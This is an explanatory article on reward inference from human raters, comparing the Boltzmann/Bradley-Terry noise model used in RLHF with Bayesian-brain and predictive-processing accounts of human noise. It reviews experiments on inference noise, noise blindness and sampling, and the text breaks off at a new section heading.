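# Can predictive-processing models of human noise replace the Boltzmann assumption when learning preferences from raters?

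## How are preferences inferred from noisy raters today?

Reward inference means estimating what a person values from what they choose, rate or do. AI developers depend on it because nobody has written a formula for what makes one chatbot answer better than another. Instead, developers pay people, called raters, to compare or score AI outputs, and use this data to fit a reward function, which gives each output a number representing how much the rater values it. Raters make mistakes, get tired and contradict one another, so any method of reward inference needs some model of human error.

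The usual model, Boltzmann rationality, has a single parameter and describes a rater who tends to pick the better option, more reliably when the difference between options is large. Error is described differently in predictive processing, a version of the Bayesian brain hypothesis, which holds that the brain combines noisy evidence with prior beliefs approximately by Bayes' rule. In predictive processing, layered models predict their input, and prediction errors correct the models. Noise enters at several stages between seeing an option and responding to it, and prior beliefs cancel part of the noise. Whether such a model could replace the Boltzmann model depends first on what the Boltzmann model assumes.

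### From comparisons to a reward model

Most rater data goes into reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, last revised November 2026) describes this training method in three steps. The developer first trains a language model to follow instructions. Raters then compare pairs of its answers, and the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict those comparisons. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

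A rater typically sees one prompt and two answers, and marks a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Some developers use eight points, which rules out ties. Developers often discard the strength of the preference and keep only the winner. A human comparison costs about a dollar, sometimes more than ten, while a judgment by an AI model costs less than a cent. Many developers therefore mix the two, in proportions they do not publish, though Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still regard human comparisons as a competitive advantage.

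To turn choices into numbers, the developer needs a rule that links reward to the probability of a choice. Boltzmann rationality supplies one. If a person chooses from a set of options C, the probability of choosing option A is

P(A) = exp(β · r(A)) / Σ exp(β · r(c)), with the sum running over every option c in C.

Here r is the reward function and β, the rationality parameter, sets how consistently choices follow reward. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β goes to infinity the person always takes the best option. With only two options the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

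P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (r(A) − r(B)))).

If answer A is worth 1 unit more than answer B, the model predicts that raters will choose A 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3.

The reward model usually starts as a copy of the language model, with a small added layer that outputs one number per answer. Training reduces a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. With β fixed at 1 and a predicted gap of 1 between the two scores, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picked the higher-scored answer and 1.31 if the rater picked the other. A surprising choice therefore pushes the scores together harder than an expected one pushes them apart. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) identifies this established method as logistic regression on reward differences, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies it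 as maximum-likelihood estimation of a discrete-choice model, the kind economists fit to consumer purchases.

According to Lambert, most preference tuning of language models still uses Bradley-Terry models. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes one large deployment, the social chatbots that Meta runs on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators ranked pairs of replies by how engaging they were. The team trained Bradley-Terry reward models, built on a 70-billion-parameter network, on these rankings and used their scores to guide training over 15 generations of the chatbot. The team also tried to learn from users' behaviour, such as emoji reactions, but found those signals noisy even after heavy filtering and kept the annotators' preferences as the main reward.

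Developers need no rater where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, because they can train on the result of that check. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, still uses raters but skips the separate reward model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) shows that the method's loss comes from substituting the language model's own probabilities into the Bradley-Terry formula. The method therefore makes the same assumptions about human error.

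### The rationality parameter and the scale of reward

In the Bradley-Terry formula, reward enters only through the product β · (r(A) − r(B)). The predictions therefore stay the same if we add 10 to the reward of every answer to a prompt, or if we multiply every reward by a constant k and divide β by k. For example, a gap of 1 at β = 3, a gap of 3 at β = 1 and a gap of 6 at β = 0.5 all predict 95% agreement. Since the same rescaling works for every pair of answers at once, no number of comparisons can distinguish the three cases. Agreement of 95% may mean that careful raters saw a small difference, or that careless raters saw a large one.

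Only differences between rewards matter, so the zero point of the reward scale is arbitrary. The unit is arbitrary only if β is also unknown, so Raheja and Pochhi are slightly off when they call the reward "scale-free" on the ground that only differences matter. In practice, developers set β to 1 by convention, which makes the size of the fitted rewards depend on how consistent the raters are. A noisier pool of raters yields a reward model with smaller gaps between scores than a more consistent pool with exactly the same values.

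This does little harm when all the data share a single β, because the ranking of answers stays the same. In the last step of RLHF, the developer maximises reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the original language model. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty, which the developer has to tune anyway. Some relative information is also preserved. If two raters share a reward function and one has log-odds of 3 on a pair where the other has log-odds of 1, the first is three times as consistent, whatever the unit of reward. But there is evidence that β differs from one comparison to the next, and a model with one β must then treat some differences in consistency as differences in value. How much harm a wrong β does is a separate and partly empirical question.

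### Where the formula comes from

At least four arguments lead to the same expression, and they do not all justify the same thing.

In 1959, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce started from the axiom that the odds of choosing A over B do not depend on what other options are available. It follows that each option has a positive weight v, and that a person chooses A with probability v(A) divided by the sum of the weights of all available options. Writing v as exp(β · r) gives the Boltzmann formula. This step only relabels the weights, since any positive number can be written as an exponential. The substantive assumption is that r measures what the person cares about, and Luce's axiom does not support it.

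The axiom also has a well-known counterexample, based on an objection the economist Gérard Debreu raised in 1960. Suppose a commuter is indifferent between driving and taking a red bus, and chooses each half the time. If a blue bus is added that differs only in its paint, we would expect the commuter to still drive half the time, but the formula predicts a third for each option. The formula obeys the independence of irrelevant alternatives, while people choosing among near-identical options do not. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) mistakenly lists this principle among those that Boltzmann rationality violates. The problem doesn't arise when a rater sees only two answers at a time, but it returns when the set of options is large and full of near-duplicates, such as all the routes a person could have walked.

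A second line of argument starts from noise. In a random utility model, a person has a true value for each option, random noise is added to each value, and the person picks the option with the higher total. Louis Thurstone proposed such a model in 1927 with Gaussian noise. If the noise instead follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that describes the largest of many random draws, the choice probabilities are exactly Boltzmann. β is then an inverse measure of noise, so the noise on each value has a standard deviation of about 1.28/β. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) write the general probability of choosing A over B as P = F(r(A) − r(B)), where F is any suitably symmetric rising curve and is determined by the assumed noise distribution.

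For moderate gaps in value between two options, the choice between Gumbel noise (Bradley-Terry) and Gaussian noise (Thurstone) makes little difference. With the two curves matched in scale, a gap of 1 gives 73% under Bradley-Terry and 72% under Thurstone, and a gap of 3 gives 95% and 96%. At a gap of 6, however, the logistic curve predicts an error about once in 400 choices and the Gaussian about once in 4,700, so a single careless click on an easy pair moves a Gaussian fit much further. The shape of the curve matters less here than an assumption both models share, that noise is added once, to a finished value, independently of what the options contain. A single noise term therefore has to account for misreading an answer, misjudging it and pressing the wrong button.

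The third derivation uses maximum entropy and makes no claim about how the person chooses. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) considers a person who satisfices, Herbert Simon's term for settling for good enough. An observer knows only that the person's expected reward falls short of the best available by some amount ε. Of the many choice distributions that fit this description, the one that adds no further information is the one with maximum entropy. This is the Boltzmann distribution, with a β that falls as ε rises. For two options whose rewards differ by 1, an average shortfall of 0.27 corresponds to β = 1, and 0.05 to β = 3. The argument is respectable when nothing else is known about the rater, but it gives no reason to keep the formula once something else is known, for instance that raters favour long answers.

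Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun offered a fourth route in 2013, which Cundy and Filan summarise. Their agent begins with default probabilities for its actions and pays a cost, measured in relative entropy, for moving away from them. The best trade between reward and cost is

P(A) ∝ P₀(A) · exp(β · r(A)),

where P₀ is the default and a larger β means that deliberation is cheaper. When the agent starts out indifferent, P₀ is the same for every option and drops out, which leaves Boltzmann rationality. Take a rater who by default leans 70 to 30 towards whichever answer comes first. At β = 1, this rater picks an answer that is better by 1 unit 86% of the time if it comes first and only 54% of the time if it comes second. Of the four arguments this one comes closest to the Bayesian-brain picture, since it has room for a prior. Standard practice assumes the prior away.

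### A designer's stated goal as a noisy choice

Researchers soon applied the formula to things that do not look like choices. In one influential case, *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applied it to reward functions that engineers write by hand. In the paper's running example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it only on terrain with dirt and grass. Later the robot encounters lava, which her reward function does not sensibly account for, and drives straight through it.

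Their proposal was to treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one. Let w be the weights of the true reward, w̃ the weights that the designer wrote down (the proxy), M̃ the training environment, and φ(ξ) a list of features of a path ξ, such as how many grass cells it crosses. The likelihood is

P(w̃ | w, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w · φ(ξ)]),

where the expectation runs over the paths that a robot following w̃ would take in M̃. The probability that a designer writes a given proxy thus rises exponentially with the true value of the behaviour it produces in training. Bayes' rule then turns the likelihood into a distribution over w.

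In the lava case, the training paths never touch lava. A proxy with any lava weight would have produced the same behaviour there, so the designer's choice of proxy carries no information about lava, and the robot's uncertainty about it stays as wide as its prior. To use that uncertainty, the robot must also plan cautiously, choosing the path that does best under the worst plausible reward, because planning on the average reward would ignore the uncertainty. In simulated grids where 5% of the test cells were lava, a robot that took the proxy literally often drove into it, while the cautious robot largely avoided it. The advantage shrank when the proxy ran on the output of a terrain classifier, which sometimes labelled lava as the target. Caution also has a drawback, since the same robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

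Normalising the likelihood is demanding because it requires summing over every proxy the designer might have written and solving a planning problem for each, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used approximations. A follow-up paper, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), explains that the calculation also assumes the system knows which proxies the designer could choose from and what behaviour each would have produced.

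### One formula for many kinds of feedback

Jeon and colleagues generalised the idea. They observed that most ways of teaching a machine what one wants amount to a choice from some set of options, often a set that nobody lists. Their framework, reward-rational choice, has two ingredients besides β: the set of options C, and a grounding function ψ that translates each option into behaviour whose reward the system can evaluate. The probability of a piece of feedback c is then

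P(c | r, C) = exp(β · E[r(ξ)]) / Σ exp(β · E[r(ξ′)]),

where ξ is the behaviour that ψ assigns to c and the sum covers the behaviour ξ′ assigned to each option in C.

| Feedback | Options the person chose among | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two behaviours on display | The behaviour itself |
| Demonstration | Every behaviour the person could have shown | The behaviour itself |
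| Physical correction | Every push the person could have given the robot | The robot's planned path, smoothly deformed by the push |
| Switching off | Switch off, or do nothing | The path frozen at that moment, or the path completed |
| Written reward function | Every reward function the designer might have written | What the robot does in training under that function |

The Boltzmann model becomes the Bradley-Terry model when the feedback is a comparison, and inverse reward design when the feedback is a written reward function. A system that receives several kinds of feedback can multiply their likelihoods, with a separate β for each kind, if the pieces of feedback are independent given the reward. In simulations, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were the most informative feedback at the start, when the system had little information about the reward, and that comparisons were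 more informative later, for refining its estimate.

The unification is useful, but it applies one theory of error to very different acts. A shove to a robot arm depends on muscle control, while a written reward function is the product of weeks of thought, yet the framework models both with the same exponential curve and lets only β differ. Jeon and colleagues also acknowledge the risk that, outside explicit comparisons, the option set is a guess. If a demonstrator never thought of the shorter route, the system will infer that the demonstrator disliked it.

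### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Whether raters' errors are random or systematic matters more than how large they are. Random errors are equally likely to go in either direction and are independent between raters, while systematic errors repeatedly go in the same direction.

Suppose a correct but hesitant answer is worth 1 unit more than a confident wrong one, with β = 1. Raters with only random error choose the correct answer 73% of the time, and a developer can estimate the gap to any precision by collecting enough comparisons. But suppose every rater also gives confident prose an undeserved bonus of 1.5 units. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this fault in a labeller who rewards confidence in a wrong answer. The apparent gap is now −0.5, and raters choose the correct answer 38% of the time. Increasing the number of comparisons from a thousand to a hundred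 thousand reduces the standard error from about 0.07 to 0.007, but the estimate still centres on −0.5 instead of the true gap of 1.

Even random errors don't fully average out. If a tenth of all labels are swapped by accident, a Bradley-Terry fit to each pair keeps the options in the right order but distorts the spacing between them, turning a true gap of 1 into 0.78 and a true gap of 3 into 1.83.

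Experiments with corrupted labels broadly fit this picture. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports reward models' scores on RewardBench, which tests whether a model ranks the better of two answers higher, so guessing gives about 0.5. The score was 0.804 with a quarter of the training labels random and 0.757 with half random, and it fell to 0.532 only when all of them were random. A systematic shift in the ratings barely changed the results, probably because the shift was unrelated to what the answers contain and so gave a ranking model nothing to learn from. The system in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) had to predict the ratings themselves, and shifts did make its predictions worse. Its fit to the ratings stayed above an R² of 0.50 with random noise in 30% of the data, but fell below 0.40 when half the data carried systematic distortions. Because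 the levels of contamination differ, these two figures show the direction of the effect better than its size.

Systematic rater error is harmful when it depends on the content of the answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters who share working conditions can share such errors, and that a reward model will learn them. Under an exact Bradley-Terry fit, any shift in the raters' log-odds produces an equal shift in the fitted reward gap. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI feedback has low noise and high bias. That may be right as a comparison, but Lambert also warns in the same book that raters favor flattery, length and formatting. Nie and colleagues filtered out pairs that differed too much in length or number of emoji so that their reward model would not learn those cues.

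Raters often disagree without any of them being in error, but the formula treats their disagreement as noise around one true reward. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to B, but a Bradley-Terry model fitted to all the pairs, each compared equally often, gives B the highest reward. By a theorem that Halpern and colleagues present, such a model ranks answers by their average win rate, and B wins 70% of its comparisons while A wins 60%.

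Changing β fixes none of this. It changes how steep the curve is, but for every positive β the curve passes through 50% where the rewards are equal, so the formula cannot describe a rater who reliably picks the worse of two answers. Fitting it to that rater's choices gives the worse answer the higher reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this limitation in their own designer model, which assumes independent errors, and left systematic errors to later work. *ABC-Align* (2026) simulates the extreme case. Alongside human labels with Gaussian noise on the reward gap, it includes an artificial teacher whose reward weights are skewed away from the true ones but who makes no random errors, and so would count as perfectly rational if judged only by consistency.

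## What do Bayesian-brain theories say human noise is, and where has it been measured?

The Boltzmann model takes the value a rater assigns to an answer as given. Bayesian-brain theories also model how the rater arrives at that value, by combining uncertain evidence about the answer's quality with prior beliefs. These prior beliefs make the rater's judgments less variable but bias them towards what the rater expected.

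Writers often conflate the Bayesian brain hypothesis, which is about what the brain computes, with predictive processing, which is about how it does so. In predictive processing, each layer predicts the activity of the layer below, and the mismatch travels upwards as a prediction error, weighted by its precision (the inverse of its variance). Active inference extends this scheme to action by treating preferences as expectations about outcomes.

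The neuroscientists Laurence Aitchison and Máté Lengyel pointed out in 2017 that prediction errors and Bayesian inference can occur separately. Video compression stores the differences between predicted and actual frames without doing any Bayesian inference, and a brain could do Bayesian inference by drawing random samples, without computing prediction errors. Most experiments on human noise test only the claim that the brain does Bayesian inference. They compare people's choices with those of an ideal Bayesian observer, and choices provide little evidence about the signals that pass between layers of the brain.

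### How prior beliefs cancel noise

Suppose a rater expects answers to have an average quality of μ, with variance σ₀². Reading one answer gives the rater an impression x, which equals the true quality plus Gaussian noise with variance σ². If the prior is Gaussian too, Bayes' rule gives

estimate = μ + w · (x − μ), where w = σ₀² / (σ₀² + σ²).

The difference x − μ is the prediction error, and the weight w sets how far the estimate moves towards the impression. w is the precision of the impression divided by the sum of the precisions of the impression and the prior. The noisier the impression, the closer the estimate stays to the prior mean, an effect called shrinkage.

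A rater who expects a quality of 5 out of 10, with a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 4, gives each impression a weight of 0.2. For an answer whose true quality is 7, the rater's impressions scatter around 7 with a standard deviation of 2, but the estimates scatter around 5.4 with a standard deviation of only 0.4. If the prior matches the real spread of quality, this shrinkage reduces the mean squared error across all answers from 4 to 0.8. But for an exceptional answer with a true quality of 9, it increases the mean squared error from 4 to about 10. Shrinkage thus reduces random error but adds systematic error, which more raters will not remove if they all share a prior.

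The same formula describes how to combine two sources of evidence, with the second source in place of the prior. Stengård and van den Berg (2019), in *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception*, list many experiments in which people weighted two cues by their reliability, for instance when judging an object's height by sight and touch. For combining evidence with a prior, Acerbi, Vijayakumar and Wolpert (2014), in *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference*, report that people's behavior matches Bayesian predictions qualitatively but only sometimes quantitatively.

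Predictive processing stacks such updates. Suppose the rater is also learning how good a particular chatbot is. Let m be the average quality the rater expects of chatbots in general, b the average quality of this chatbot, q the quality of the present answer and x the rater's impression of it. The rater expects b to vary around m with variance τ₂², and q to vary around b with variance τ₁². There are then three precision-weighted prediction errors:

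(x − q) / σ², (q − b) / τ₁² and (b − m) / τ₂².

The rater's estimates of q and b each keep rising as long as the error below is larger than the error above. They stop changing when all three errors are equal, which is also the exact Bayesian solution. The total surprise, x − m, is then split among the three gaps in proportion to their variances. For example, with m = 5, x = 8 and all variances equal to 1, the rater concludes that the answer is worth 7 and that the chatbot averages 6. If the reading noise has a variance of 4, the two estimates fall to 6 and 5.5, because the rater attributes more of the surprise to misreading.

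### Four places where noise can enter

In this example, all the noise is in the impression x, and the brain does the rest of the arithmetic perfectly. A layered noise model instead gives each stage its own noise parameter. Consider a rater who compares two chatbot answers about the dose of a medicine. Encoding noise makes the rater misread a decimal point. Inference noise arises when the rater reads everything correctly but combines it unreliably, perhaps by giving one reassuring detail too much weight this time. Valuation noise makes the rater waver over how much a friendly tone is worth, and response noise makes the rater click A when they mean B.

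In *Noise in Cognition*, Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues (2025) group inference and valuation noise together as computational noise, and argue that it makes up most of the noise in both perception and preference. Part of their evidence comes from gambles with printed odds, which leave almost nothing to misperceive. When two gambles have similar expected values, people who see the same pair again reverse their choice about 25% of the time. When one gamble dominates the other, meaning it is at least as good in every respect, people were inconsistent only 2.4% and 5.5% of the time in two studies. For example, a 15% chance of £30 and a 10% chance of £10 dominates a 10% chance of £30 and a 15% chance of £10. Slips of the finger are as likely on obvious choices as on hard ones, so they can't account for the 25%. The contrast isn't decisive, because people may have a separate habit of spotting dominated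 options.

The stages are hard to separate because errors at different stages can produce the same behaviour. If a person counts clicks and gets the total wrong, they may have misheard a click or lost count. An experiment therefore has to vary something that affects only one stage.

### Noise in combining evidence

Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues (2016), in *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality*, varied the amount of evidence by showing 63 participants sequences of 2 to 16 striped patterns, called cards, at about three per second. Participants judged which of two or three decks the cards came from. The tilts in each deck varied widely around that deck's average, so a single card provided little evidence. An ideal observer computes a log-likelihood for each card, which measures how strongly the card's tilt supports each deck, and adds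 these up.

Drugowitsch and colleagues modelled three ways in which this process could go wrong:

- Encoding noise changes the perceived tilt of each card before the observer works out the log-likelihood.
- Inference noise adds a random error each time the observer adds a card to the running total.
- Response noise leaves the total z for each deck intact, but the observer chooses deck k with a probability proportional to exp(β · z).

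The response rule is the Boltzmann formula with accumulated evidence in place of reward. It predicts the same amount of noise however many cards a person has seen. But the variance of people's choices around the ideal ones rose almost linearly with the number of cards, so response noise cannot be the only source of variance.

Encoding noise would also build up from card to card, but it would have to be implausibly large to explain the errors. The smallest tilt people could reliably detect would have had to be 19 degrees with two decks and 23 with three, although the cards were equally easy to see in both conditions. In a second experiment, the researchers measured this threshold directly, by sometimes asking only about the last card, and found it was 2.4 degrees. The choices were more than a trillion times as probable under the inference model as under either of the other two (Bayes factors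 above 10¹²). When the researchers fitted all three kinds of noise together, inference noise accounted for 89% of the variability in the first experiment and 96% in the second, and response noise for about 5% and 3%.

The standard deviation of inference noise grows with the square root of the number of cards, so a Boltzmann model of such a task can't use a constant β. The β that best describes a person's use of the evidence would halve between 4 cards and 16. This may not carry over to raters. They also combine many small pieces of evidence when they read a long answer, but they can reread it, while the cards appeared only briefly. Extra time alone may not help much, though, since Stengård and van den Berg found no sign that people came closer to ideal performance when they could look for as long as they liked.

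### Noise, or mistakes that nobody has modelled

Jeffrey Beck and colleagues argued in "Not noisy, just wrong" (2012) that variability that looks random may only reflect the experimenter's ignorance. If people reason by a rule that differs from the ideal one, their choices will depart from the ideal in a way that depends on the details of each trial. A researcher who doesn't know the rule will see noise, even if the person would make the same choice if the trial were repeated.

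Showing people the same trial twice can distinguish random errors from errors that follow a fixed rule. Suppose someone chooses wrongly on 20% of trials. If the errors are random and independent, their two answers to a repeated trial agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If the errors follow a fixed rule, the answers always agree.

Drugowitsch and colleagues used this method in a third experiment, repeating every card sequence without telling the participants. About a third of the excess variability was systematic and two-thirds was random. People gave too much weight to recent cards and to cards tilted close to vertical or horizontal. These known biases explained 72% of the systematic part with two decks and 46% with three.

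The method captures every stable mistake, including those nobody can describe, but it counts a mistake as random if the person's rule changes between the two presentations. Drugowitsch and colleagues looked for slowly drifting biases and found none, and the influence of the previous trial was small. This is good evidence that the brain's own computations are noisy in this task. The proportions could be different in other tasks, and judging chatbot answers is so open-ended that there are many more ways to be consistently wrong.

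### Noise that stays in what people have learned

Charles Findling, Valentin Wyart and colleagues looked for the same kind of noise in learning from reward. In their 2019 experiments, 90 people chose repeatedly between two slot machines, a setup known as a two-armed bandit, while the payouts drifted. The standard model updates the value V of a machine by a learning rate α times the prediction error, and then applies the Boltzmann formula to the values. Any choice of the machine with the lower learned value must then be a response error or deliberate exploration. Findling and colleagues added noise to the update itself:

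new V = V + α · (r − V) + ε, where ε has a standard deviation of ζ · |r − V|.

Here r is the payout and ζ sets the noise level. If a person values a machine at 50 and receives 70, then with α = 0.5 and ζ = 0.3 the new value is 60 on average, with a standard deviation of 6. Response noise disappears after each choice, while an error in V persists and influences later choices, so a model can separate the two. Sanborn and colleagues report that the model with update noise matched people's behaviour best. Findling and colleagues attributed to update noise most of the choices that went against the learned values.

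People also seem to regulate this noise. *Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty* found that people chose more variably but learned more precisely in a volatile condition than in two others. A model with a single noise parameter would not capture this, because the two changes go in opposite directions.

Some imprecision may even be useful. Findling and Wyart (2024), in *Computation noise promotes zero-shot adaptation to uncertainty during decision-making*, trained small artificial neural networks to link single symbols to actions, then tested them on sequences of different symbols. Networks without internal noise used only the first symbol. Networks with noise combined the symbols and chose correctly 87% of the time, against 92% for an ideal observer. Switching the noise off after training made them perform worse. So noise can help a network generalise,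 but this doesn't establish that it does so in people.

### Do people know how noisy they are?

The shrinkage formula works properly only if the brain uses the right value of σ². *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference* (Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues, 2019) tested whether it does in six experiments with 128 participants. People saw eight striped patches for 150 milliseconds and judged whether their average tilt was clockwise or anticlockwise. The researchers made the task harder by lowering the contrast, which adds encoding noise, or by making the eight tilts differ, which adds noise when people average them. Each change lowered accuracy by about 12%.

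On some trials, participants saw a cue indicating the answer that was 75% likely to be correct. An ideal observer relies more on such a cue when the evidence is noisier. Participants did so when the contrast was low, but when the tilts varied they relied on the cue less than in the easy condition. They were also overconfident on these trials, and less willing to skip them for a fixed 75% chance of being marked correct.

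Herce Castañón and colleagues compared three Bayesian models of this behaviour. In the first, the observer knows about all their own noise. In the second, the observer cannot tell how variable the tilts are. In the third, the observer allows for encoding noise but ignores the noise from averaging. The third model fitted best. Its Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which scores fit with a penalty for extra parameters, was 33 points lower than the first model's and 20 lower than the second's. Researchers usually treat a difference above 10 as very strong evidence. People behaved this way even when they noticed the variation. In a fourth experiment they classified it correctly 76% of the time, and on those trials they still relied less on the cue than they did at low contrast.

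Noise blindness makes raters too confident, and they shrink their estimates too little toward their prior beliefs. Suppose the earlier rater, whose prior variance is 1, has a noise variance of 4, with 1 from reading and 3 from combining what they read. If the rater is blind to the noise from combining, they use a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.2. Their estimates then scatter two and a half times as widely, and their average squared error is 1.25 instead of 0.8.

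Not every study finds noise blindness. Remington, Parks and Jazayeri (2018), in *Late Bayesian inference in mental transformations*, found that people relied more on prior expectations in tasks with more complex mental steps, as they should if they allow for noise in those steps. Lack of feedback can't explain why this result differs from Herce Castañón's, since participants in that study learned after every trial whether they had been right. Noise blindness may therefore depend on the kind of mental operation, and nobody has tested whether it occurs when people judge written answers.

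A related problem arises when people learn about a changing world. If a quantity drifts between observations, the learner's prior variance grows by some amount v each time, and the weight becomes

w = (σ₀² + v) / (σ₀² + v + σ²).

This weight is the ideal learning rate. With σ₀² = 1 and σ² = 4, it is 0.2 when nothing drifts and 0.5 when v = 3. If nothing drifts but the noise variance σ² rises to 9, it falls to 0.1. Volatility and noise both make outcomes more variable, but volatility raises the ideal learning rate while noise lowers it.

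Pulcu and Browning, in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, varied volatility and noise independently while 70 people chose between shapes that brought wins and losses. Participants learned faster when volatility was high, as they should, but they didn't consistently learn more slowly when noise was high. When volatility was low, extra noise made them learn faster.

To explain this, Pulcu and Browning built a layered Bayesian observer that tracks the average outcome, the noise around that average, the speed at which the average drifts, and changes in both the noise and the speed. The intact observer responded correctly to both kinds of uncertainty. Removing its ability to track changes in noise made it far more sensitive to noise than people were. It matched people best when its estimates were blurred, in the extreme case so much that it could only distinguish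 "high" from "low". The blurred observer often misclassified noise as change, and people's learning rates were close to ideal given its estimates. Its average BIC was 235, compared with 246 for a simple learning model and 281 for one with separate parameters for each block.

Some of this agreement is built in, because Pulcu and Browning chose the amount of blur to fit each participant's choices. They therefore checked the model against participants' pupil size, which tends to grow as people update their beliefs. The blurred estimates of noise explained a little variation in pupil size that the intact observer did not (p = 0.04), but the blurred estimates of volatility explained no additional variation. Pulcu and Browning caution that there is little evidence that the brain represents uncertainty as their model does. In *The relationship between anxious traits and learning about changes in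 stochasticity* (2025), participants were less likely to repeat a choice after a win when outcomes were noisy, so people may respond to noise even if they are poor at recognising it.

### Heavy tails, slow drifts and the sampling account

All these models assume that noise is Gaussian, or nearly so, and independent across trials. Sanborn and colleagues argue that both assumptions are usually wrong. They draw on experiments in which people give numerical estimates, because choices between two options reveal little about the shape of the noise.

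In one experiment, people tried to tap a key every three seconds without feedback. Most changes from one interval to the next were small, but a few were very large. Changes rare enough to fall three standard deviations from the mean under Gaussian noise were actually about five away. Errors were also correlated across long stretches of trials (long-range autocorrelation), and large changes tended to follow other large changes. In some reaction-time tasks, these slow fluctuations explain more of the variation than anything the experimenter manipulated.

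If raters' errors behave like this, more data from the same rater adds less information than it seems to. Suppose one rater scores the same answer 100 times, and the errors in any two scores have a correlation of 0.1. The average of those 100 scores is only about as reliable as the average of 9 scores with independent errors.

Sanborn and colleagues think the noise has this structure because the brain approximates Bayesian inference by sampling. Calculating the exact probability of every possible interpretation of a scene or a text is infeasible, but a sampler considers only one hypothesis at a time. It proposes a small random change to its current hypothesis and always accepts the result if it is more probable. If the result is half as probable, the sampler accepts it half the time. Over a long run, the time spent on each hypothesis is proportional to its probability, so the sampler approximates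 Bayes' rule without calculating the whole distribution.

Because each hypothesis resembles the last, the errors are correlated. A more elaborate version runs several searches at once and sometimes swaps between them. This produces occasional large jumps, heavy tails and long-range autocorrelation. In a price-prediction task, this version fitted the great majority of participants better than models without sampling.

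On this account, apparent response noise can arise during inference. Suppose the evidence gives a rater a 70% belief that answer A is better. A rater who draws one sample from that belief and follows it chooses A 70% of the time, which matches the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 and the log-probability of being right in place of reward. A rater who follows the majority of five independent samples chooses A 84% of the time. The rater's values and evidence are the same in both cases, but the second involves more thought. This could explain why time pressure and distraction make choices less predictable.

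The sampling account is promising but incomplete. Most of the evidence about the shape of the noise comes from estimates of time, price and probability, and Sanborn and colleagues say they have not yet extended their full model to preferences. They also cite a comparison of models of computational noise in perception, in which simple sampling on its own ranked only third. Dependence between trials can also arise without sampling. *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction* derives it from a penalty on holding precise beliefs. The best belief under this penalty is the exact Bayesian one raised to the power 1/(λ + 1), where λ is the size of the penalty. With λ = 1, odds of 9 to 1 shrink to 3 to 1. Because this happens at every update, old evidence fades exponentially and recent events have too much influence, even though nothing in the process is random.

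### Can a Bayesian model fit anything?

A Bayesian modeller chooses the prior, the noise and the penalty for errors, and with enough freedom in these choices can make almost any behaviour look optimal. Abraham Wald proved a precise version of this in the 1940s. If the world can be in only finitely many states, a decision rule is optimal under some prior unless another rule does better in every state.

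Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal inference with suboptimal models*, treat this freedom as an advantage. They argue that harmful behaviour such as addiction is not evidence against optimal inference, because inference is optimal relative to a person's own beliefs, and that the scientist's task is to find those beliefs. This may be a useful way to study patients, but as a claim about how the brain works it is close to unfalsifiable, because any failure of the model can be blamed on an unusual prior.

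Stengård and van den Berg describe a more practical form of the objection. Most studies estimate the level of sensory noise from the same choices that the model is meant to explain. A model that assumes perfect reasoning can then fit errors caused by bad reasoning, because they are counted as sensory noise or occasional lapses of attention.

To limit the model's freedom, the researchers restricted its noise parameters in advance. They also measured how well each of thirty people could see tilt in a separate task, then used those measurements to set the difficulty of each person's search for a tilted ellipse among others. People fell 18% short of ideal performance on a standard measure of sensitivity. A Bayesian model with errors in its calculations explained the results better than a flawless Bayesian model and better than ten models based on simple rules of thumb. This was a fair test that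 the Bayesian approach could have lost. But the winning model represents every kind of faulty calculation by a single Gaussian error, which may have a bias, so it can show that the calculations are imperfect without identifying what is wrong with them.

Other experiments answer the objection similarly, by showing that a particular Bayesian model can fail even if the general framework cannot. Drugowitsch and colleagues measured people's tilt threshold separately and found it was about a tenth of what was needed to explain people's errors by poor eyesight. Herce Castañón and colleagues estimated each person's noise from trials without a helpful cue, then predicted the results of trials with a cue without adjusting any further parameters. But each test needed extra measurements of the same people, such as repeated trials or a separate test of perception, and a file of pairwise preferences usually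 contains neither.

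## Does a layered noise model predict different choices from the Boltzmann formula?

The layered noise model and the Boltzmann formula predict almost identical choices when every answer is equally hard to judge, so pairwise preferences can do little to distinguish them in that case. When one answer is harder to judge than the other, the models can disagree about which answer raters will usually choose. Both results follow from the choice rule of a simple Bayesian rater.

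### The choice rule of a Bayesian rater

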